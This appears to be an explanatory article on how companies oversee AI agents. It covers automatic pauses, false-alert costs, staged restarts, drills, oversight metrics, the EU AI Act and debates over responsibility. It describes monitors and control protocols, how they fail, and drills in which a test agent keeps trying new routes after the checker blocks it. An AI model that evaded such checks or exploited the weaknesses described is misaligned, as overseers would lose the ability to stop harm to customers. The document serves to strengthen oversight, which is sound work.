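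A rule that people are "expected" to pause an agent therefore needs a timer that stops it automatically if they don't. OpenAI wrote in August that it was working on a way to end tests automatically when the people it had paged didn't respond. The timer should also cover the case in which someone responds but can't decide. If an automatic stop fails, the screen should show the failure and an instruction for the supervisor to stop the agent by hand.

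### What needless pauses cost

Infobae points out that an automatic brake also acts on false alarms, while one that waits for a person is only as fast as that person. In the invented operation, the checker raises 4,083 alerts a day, of which 83, or 2%, are real, so pausing the agent automatically on every alert would mean 4,000 pauses a day for false alarms. The checker has already held the flagged action, so a pause protects against whatever the agent might do next.

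Suppose the system paused an agent at every alert and a supervisor took six minutes to clear each one. The 4,000 false alerts would pause agents for a total of 400 hours a day. A hundred agents work 2,400 hours a day between them, so they would spend a sixth of their time paused for false alerts.

Waiting 30 minutes before pausing avoids most of this. Suppose that in that time supervisors clear 90% of the false alerts but also 30% of the real ones. That leaves 400 false alerts and 58 real ones, so about one pause in eight is justified instead of one in 49.

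| Rule | Needless pauses a day | Justified pauses a day | How costly the prevented harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at every alert | 4,000 | 83 | 48 times the cost of a needless pause |
| Pause if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes | 400 | 58 | 7 times |
| Pause at once, but only when the flagged action is irreversible | 200 | 4 | 48 times |

If a needless pause costs $50 in delay and rework, the first rule saves money overall when the average justified pause prevents more than about $2,400 of harm. The threshold for the second rule is about $340. However, a later pause prevents less harm, because an agent can take about 200 more actions in 30 minutes.

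The company can combine the second and third rules. An agent that has just tried to do something irreversible is more worrying than one that has tried to restart the wrong server, and pausing it immediately would probably prevent more serious harm. At six minutes each, the 200 needless pauses would take up 20 hours of agents' work a day, less than 1% of the total. After other alerts, the agent could keep working, and a supervisor would have 30 minutes to clear the alert.

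OpenAI's rule covers only its most serious alerts, so a smaller share may be false. Outsiders can't check this because, as CIOL notes, OpenAI hasn't published how often it stops jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Pauses may also be less disruptive for OpenAI than for a live service, because its rule applies to research. But the company estimates that the monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the model output it monitors.

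### Restarting

A supervisor who finds that an alert about one agent was false can decide alone to let the agent continue. After a real incident, or after the shift lead has stopped a whole group of agents, two people should have to agree before the agents restart. The engineer for the affected system confirms that it is in its safe state, and the checker's owner confirms that the checker would catch the same behaviour again. OpenAI's technical report says the company will specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to use.

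A pause can create a new danger. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on 4 March in which a protective mechanism had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to its models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many of the computers out of service, which disrupted customers for about 30 minutes.

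If 60 paused agents each have a database restart waiting, ending the pause could restart the database 60 times. The company should discard the waiting actions, then have the agents measure the live systems again and propose new actions. It should also resume one agent first, and the others only after that one has worked normally for a while.

The restart on 7 July shows why repairing the known fault isn't enough to justify resuming. Until somebody understands how the agents behaved, they should return with less access and closer monitoring. OpenAI was stricter after the September incident. Mediafax reports that the company won't resume training the model involved, and The Insider reports that training of its other advanced models resumed on 1 October without internet access.

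## Judging whether the oversight works and who is responsible

The automated checker, the supervisors and the stop button can each pass separate tests and still fail when they have to work together. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's servers paged the IT staff as intended, but nobody told the operators that their alarms had stopped. A test of the paging alone would have missed this. To find such faults, a company has to start a harmful series of actions and see whether anyone stops it in time.

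### Drills of the whole chain

A whole-chain drill tests the real checker, alert queue, on-shift supervisors and stop controls by having a test agent misbehave where it can't do real damage, such as in a set of test customers' accounts. The agent might refund one test account after another and try another route whenever the checker blocks it. The drill succeeds if the live systems' logs show that the agent stopped before $5,000 had left the accounts.

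As with seeded tests, supervisors know that drills happen but not when, and they treat every alert as real. One person outside the shift knows that a drill is running and ends it if a real emergency begins. The logs record when the harm started, when the alert appeared, when a supervisor ordered a stop, and when the agent stopped.

Suppose the invented company runs 40 unannounced drills in a year. In the table, "escalated in time" means a supervisor recognised the harm and ordered a stop while it could still work.

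| Stage | Drills that reached it | Drills that passed | Pass rate | Drills lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker flagged the activity | 40 | 34 | 85% | 6 |
| A supervisor escalated it in time | 34 | 30 | 88% | 4 |
| The agent stopped before harm | 30 | 27 | 90% | 3 |

The whole chain succeeded in 27 of 40 drills (67.5%), although every stage had a pass rate of at least 85%. A manager who saw only the stage results would think the arrangement was much safer than it is.

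More drills failed at the checker than at any other stage, but a perfect checker wouldn't have rescued all six, because some would have failed at later stages. A perfect checker would have raised the chain's success rate to about 79%, perfect escalation to 76.5%, and perfect stopping to 75%. These gains are so close that the company should also consider how much work each repair would take. If all three failed stops happened because the shift lead lacked permission to withdraw one kind of credential, an engineer could fix that in an afternoon.

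Forty drills are too few to measure the success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 81%, and the company would need about 190 drills before a repair and 190 after it to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 67.5% to 80%. Drills are more useful for finding faults, so somebody should read the records of all 13 failures. When the checker misses a drill, the test team can let the drill continue to see whether a ledger comparison or an engineer who notices something odd finds the harm later. As in simulator exercises, some drills should consist of harmless activity that looks alarming.

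*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that one completed run can show that a task is feasible for an AI agent, but not how often the agent will succeed. The paper also warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Measures that can mislead

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can rarely measure this directly, because serious harm is rare. A fall from four serious incidents one year to two the next could easily be chance. Companies therefore track other figures, and any of them can look good while oversight gets worse.

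| Measure | Result that looks good | Bad cause of the same result | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Low | Supervisors approve out of habit | Detection in seeded tests |
| Average response time | Short | Supervisors decide without reading | Errors among the fastest decisions |
| Alerts per shift | Falling | The checker no longer detects some kind of harm | The checker's weekly test results |
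| Detection in seeded tests | High | The tests are easy to recognise | Whether supervisors can pick out the tests |
| Reported near misses | Few | Staff are afraid to report them | Near misses that engineers find in the logs |
| Share of actions checked | Close to 100% | The count leaves out unknown agents | The live systems' own count of actions |

The override rate, the share of proposed actions that people refuse or reverse, is especially hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. For example, two supervisors might each review 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. If one refuses only the 20 harmful actions and the other refuses only 20 harmless ones, both have an override rate of 2%.

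Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, since supervisors could meet it by refusing harmless actions. Paperwork can also distort the override rate. If supervisors must write a report when they refuse an action but not when they approve one, they have a reason to approve doubtful cases. The company could avoid this by asking for a short explanation of each decision in a random sample of approvals and refusals.

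The company should also measure what people add to the automated checker. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so that the two do better together than either does alone. Anthropic's testers fell well short of the third, since they caught almost nothing that the classifier missed.

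### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. These conditions help explain why a drill failed.

| Condition | What it means | Someone who lacks it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | A supervisor whose pause button doesn't reach every agent | Press the button during a drill and read the live systems' logs |
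| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | A supervisor who can't see that five payment servers are already out of service | Ask what the agent has changed and what it will do next |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | A supervisor too sleepy to concentrate | Compare results by hour of the shift |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests | A supervisor whose bonus depends on fast refunds | Compare decisions made with and without the bonus |

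Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to work a "pseudo-option", and give a broken stop button as an example. A working button that would halt a whole production line is a real option, even if nobody wants to press it. Engineers have to fix the broken button, while managers have to assure supervisors that nobody will punish them for a reasonable but expensive stop.

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. On their account, a person who has the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm is morally responsible for preventing it, and is an effective overseer if they also have fitting intentions. Several people can share this responsibility. Sterz and colleagues caution that the definition isn't meant as a model for legal liability.

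The conditions are easier to use for finding out why oversight fails than for certifying that it works. Sterz and colleagues say that a person has enough knowledge when they know enough to achieve their objectives, and leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting. An inspector therefore can't confirm from a training certificate that a supervisor knows enough, and someone has to observe whether the supervisor stops harmful actions.

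### Documenting oversight: the air traffic example

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who oversees an AI system and how. The template has three layers: real-time oversight corrects individual actions, systemic oversight looks for faults that recur across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces laws, contracts and company rules. Air traffic control is one of their worked examples, and the last column applies the same layers to the invented operation.

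| Layer | Air traffic control | Invented operation |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers override flight paths that the AI recommends, and supervisors move work between sectors of airspace | Supervisors refuse an action or pause an agent |
| Systemic | Engineers replay incidents and trace why the AI predicted a path wrongly | Engineers find out why agents take servers out of service without returning them |
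| Compliance | Compliance officers demand evidence and can suspend a system | Risk staff check that failed drills led to repairs |

For each layer, the organisation describes the oversight task, the people, their tools and their reporting lines. It then writes down how those people monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

In the air traffic example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommends paths that avoid collisions. A recommendation may resolve one conflict but create another. The controller can accept it, change it, reject it, or check with a pilot or supervisor. The controller can also turn off an AI function if the danger is serious. Aircraft can't be paused in the air, so many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every plane safely. An operations team that fills in the template would have to identify an equivalent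 of this backup system for its own service.

In the air traffic example, real-time oversight could fail because controllers have too much work or because it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor should act. Completing the template for a hiring system exposed a similar risk, that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding these risks on paper is useful, but members of the team that developed the template completed the examples, and Gaube and colleagues didn't compare organisations that use the template with organisations that don't. The examples therefore show that the template can prompt good questions, but they don't show whether it reduces harm.

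### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it at work. A company that builds agents for its own operations can be both. The duties below apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 concerns what the provider must build. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

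- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

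The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the Act) give as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. They exclude components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that controls fire protection in a data centre could therefore be in this category, but one that issues refunds probably would not.

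The duties for these listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. This description of the duties follows the Act as adopted in 2024, so a company unsure whether its use is covered should check the amended text.

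Sterz and colleagues studied the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. They found that Article 14 is concrete about the stop button but leaves a lot of room for interpretation in the duty to enable understanding. Its list singles out automation bias but omits exhaustion and motivation, and it covers understanding the system's output but not its input. Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. However, following a standard creates only a presumption that a company complies, so a court may still have to decide whether its oversight was effective. Results from drills would be better evidence of that than proof that a stop button exists.

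### Guidance for industrial control systems

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, to decide whether a particular job needs it, to govern and test it, and to build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely. They advise against leaving safety decisions to language models.

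The guidance is voluntary, unlike the AI Act, but its second principle adds a step that Article 14 doesn't cover, which is for the operator to ask first whether AI is the right tool. If a simple pressure switch can shut a valve reliably, the operator doesn't need an agent to do it or a supervisor to watch the agent.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask. The rules then make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can defend a tool by pointing to the person who reviews its decisions. They also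 let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when the tool causes harm.

A control room could have the same problem. Suppose a company lets agents delete customer data because a supervisor approves each deletion. If supervisors catch only 14% of harmful deletions, the company has accepted a risk because of a check that barely reduces it. Green was still critical in 2025, observing that reviewers often have a tight schedule and many cases (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

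Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss human oversight because people don't agree on what makes it effective. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but cite studies in which people did find errors by automated systems. They also describe a design that divides the work according to the software's confidence. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This improved accuracy on some tasks, which shows that people's contribution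 depends on the design. However, the method needs a fixed list of possible answers, and there usually isn't one for an agent's next action.

Green and his critics could accept the same test. Before launch, the company would run the same harmful and harmless cases through three arrangements: the old process without agents, agents with the checker alone, and agents with the checker and supervisors. If supervisors reduced the harm by a worthwhile amount, that would answer his first objection for this operation. To answer his second, the company would have to set a minimum result before the test and cancel or restrict the launch if the supervisors did not meet it.

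This test is easier to apply to a control room than to many of the government decisions Green discusses. A company that plants a wrong refund to test its reviewers already knows the right answer. A court that detains a defendant can't observe what that person would have done if released, so it can't be sure whether overriding an algorithm was right.

### Who gets the blame

When oversight fails, the person nearest the machine may get the blame for a decision that somebody else made months earlier. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. EPIC explains that the human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

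Elish developed the idea from accidents including Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they suddenly had to fly by hand. A column in The Observer applies the idea to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

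The Uber case also shows why an operator can deserve part of the blame. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to address automation complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver could intervene, but Uber had given one person a long, dull watching task of the kind people do badly.

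One reply to Elish is that responsibility can be shared. Applying Sterz and colleagues' conditions to each person helps divide it. If a supervisor allows agent 31 to disable the last payment server because the screen showed only "Risk: medium", the supervisor had the power to prevent the outage but not the knowledge. A manager who had seen drills fail on that screen and could have replaced it had both the power and the knowledge. If the screen had shown a warning that all payments would stop and an alert supervisor had still pressed "Allow once", the supervisor would bear far more of the responsibility.

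An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) examined how responsible overseers themselves feel. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had such a choice. This result fits the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, but it doesn't test Elish's claim about how other people assign blame.

A better test would give investigators accounts of the same accident that differ only in how much the operator could see and do. If they blamed a powerless operator almost as much as a powerful one, that would support Elish's claim. A company can look for the same pattern in its own incident reports by counting how often the remedy was to retrain or discipline a supervisor and how often it was to change the screen, the staffing or the agents' permissions. If nearly every report ends in retraining, somebody outside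 the operation should reread a few of them.

The checker's named owner can also be blamed for failures they couldn't control if they have no written authority to restrict the agents when a test fails. If a manager overrules the owner, the record should name the manager.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs to see how a company concludes from its test results that its oversight works. Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case as a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. They consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents, because agents may behave differently in use than they did in tests.

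For example, the company might claim that it stops at least half of all wrongful refund runs before losses reach $5,000, and offer its 27 successes in 40 drills as evidence. If only ten drills involved refunds, and all ten used a single account, they are weak evidence about an agent that spreads small refunds over a thousand customers. The company could run more varied drills or limit its claim to refund runs that use a single account.

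Evidence also goes out of date. An agent that keeps a memory can change from week to week without a software update, so each result needs an expiry date and a person responsible for renewing it. An auditor should ask for at least these documents:

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Assurance case | Claims broader than the tests behind them, and evidence past its expiry date |
| List of agents, permissions and hard limits | Agents that appear in the live systems' logs but not on the list |
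| Oversight template for each layer | Decisions that belong to nobody, or to two people |
| Logs of every drill, including cancelled ones | Drills that somebody cancelled after they began to go badly |
| Checker's test results for each kind of harm | Results from a version that is no longer in use |
| Rosters, login records and certificates | Hours with too few people, or people who handled alerts they weren't certified for |
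| Incident reports | What the supervisor could see and do at the time, and what the company repaired |
| Records of accepted risks | Who accepted each risk, and any launch that followed a failed test |

For each drill or incident they pick, the auditor should read the original logs instead of a summary. They should also start one drill during the audit, at an hour the company didn't choose. Seeing whether a night shift has to look up the stop procedure will tell the auditor more than reading the procedure will.
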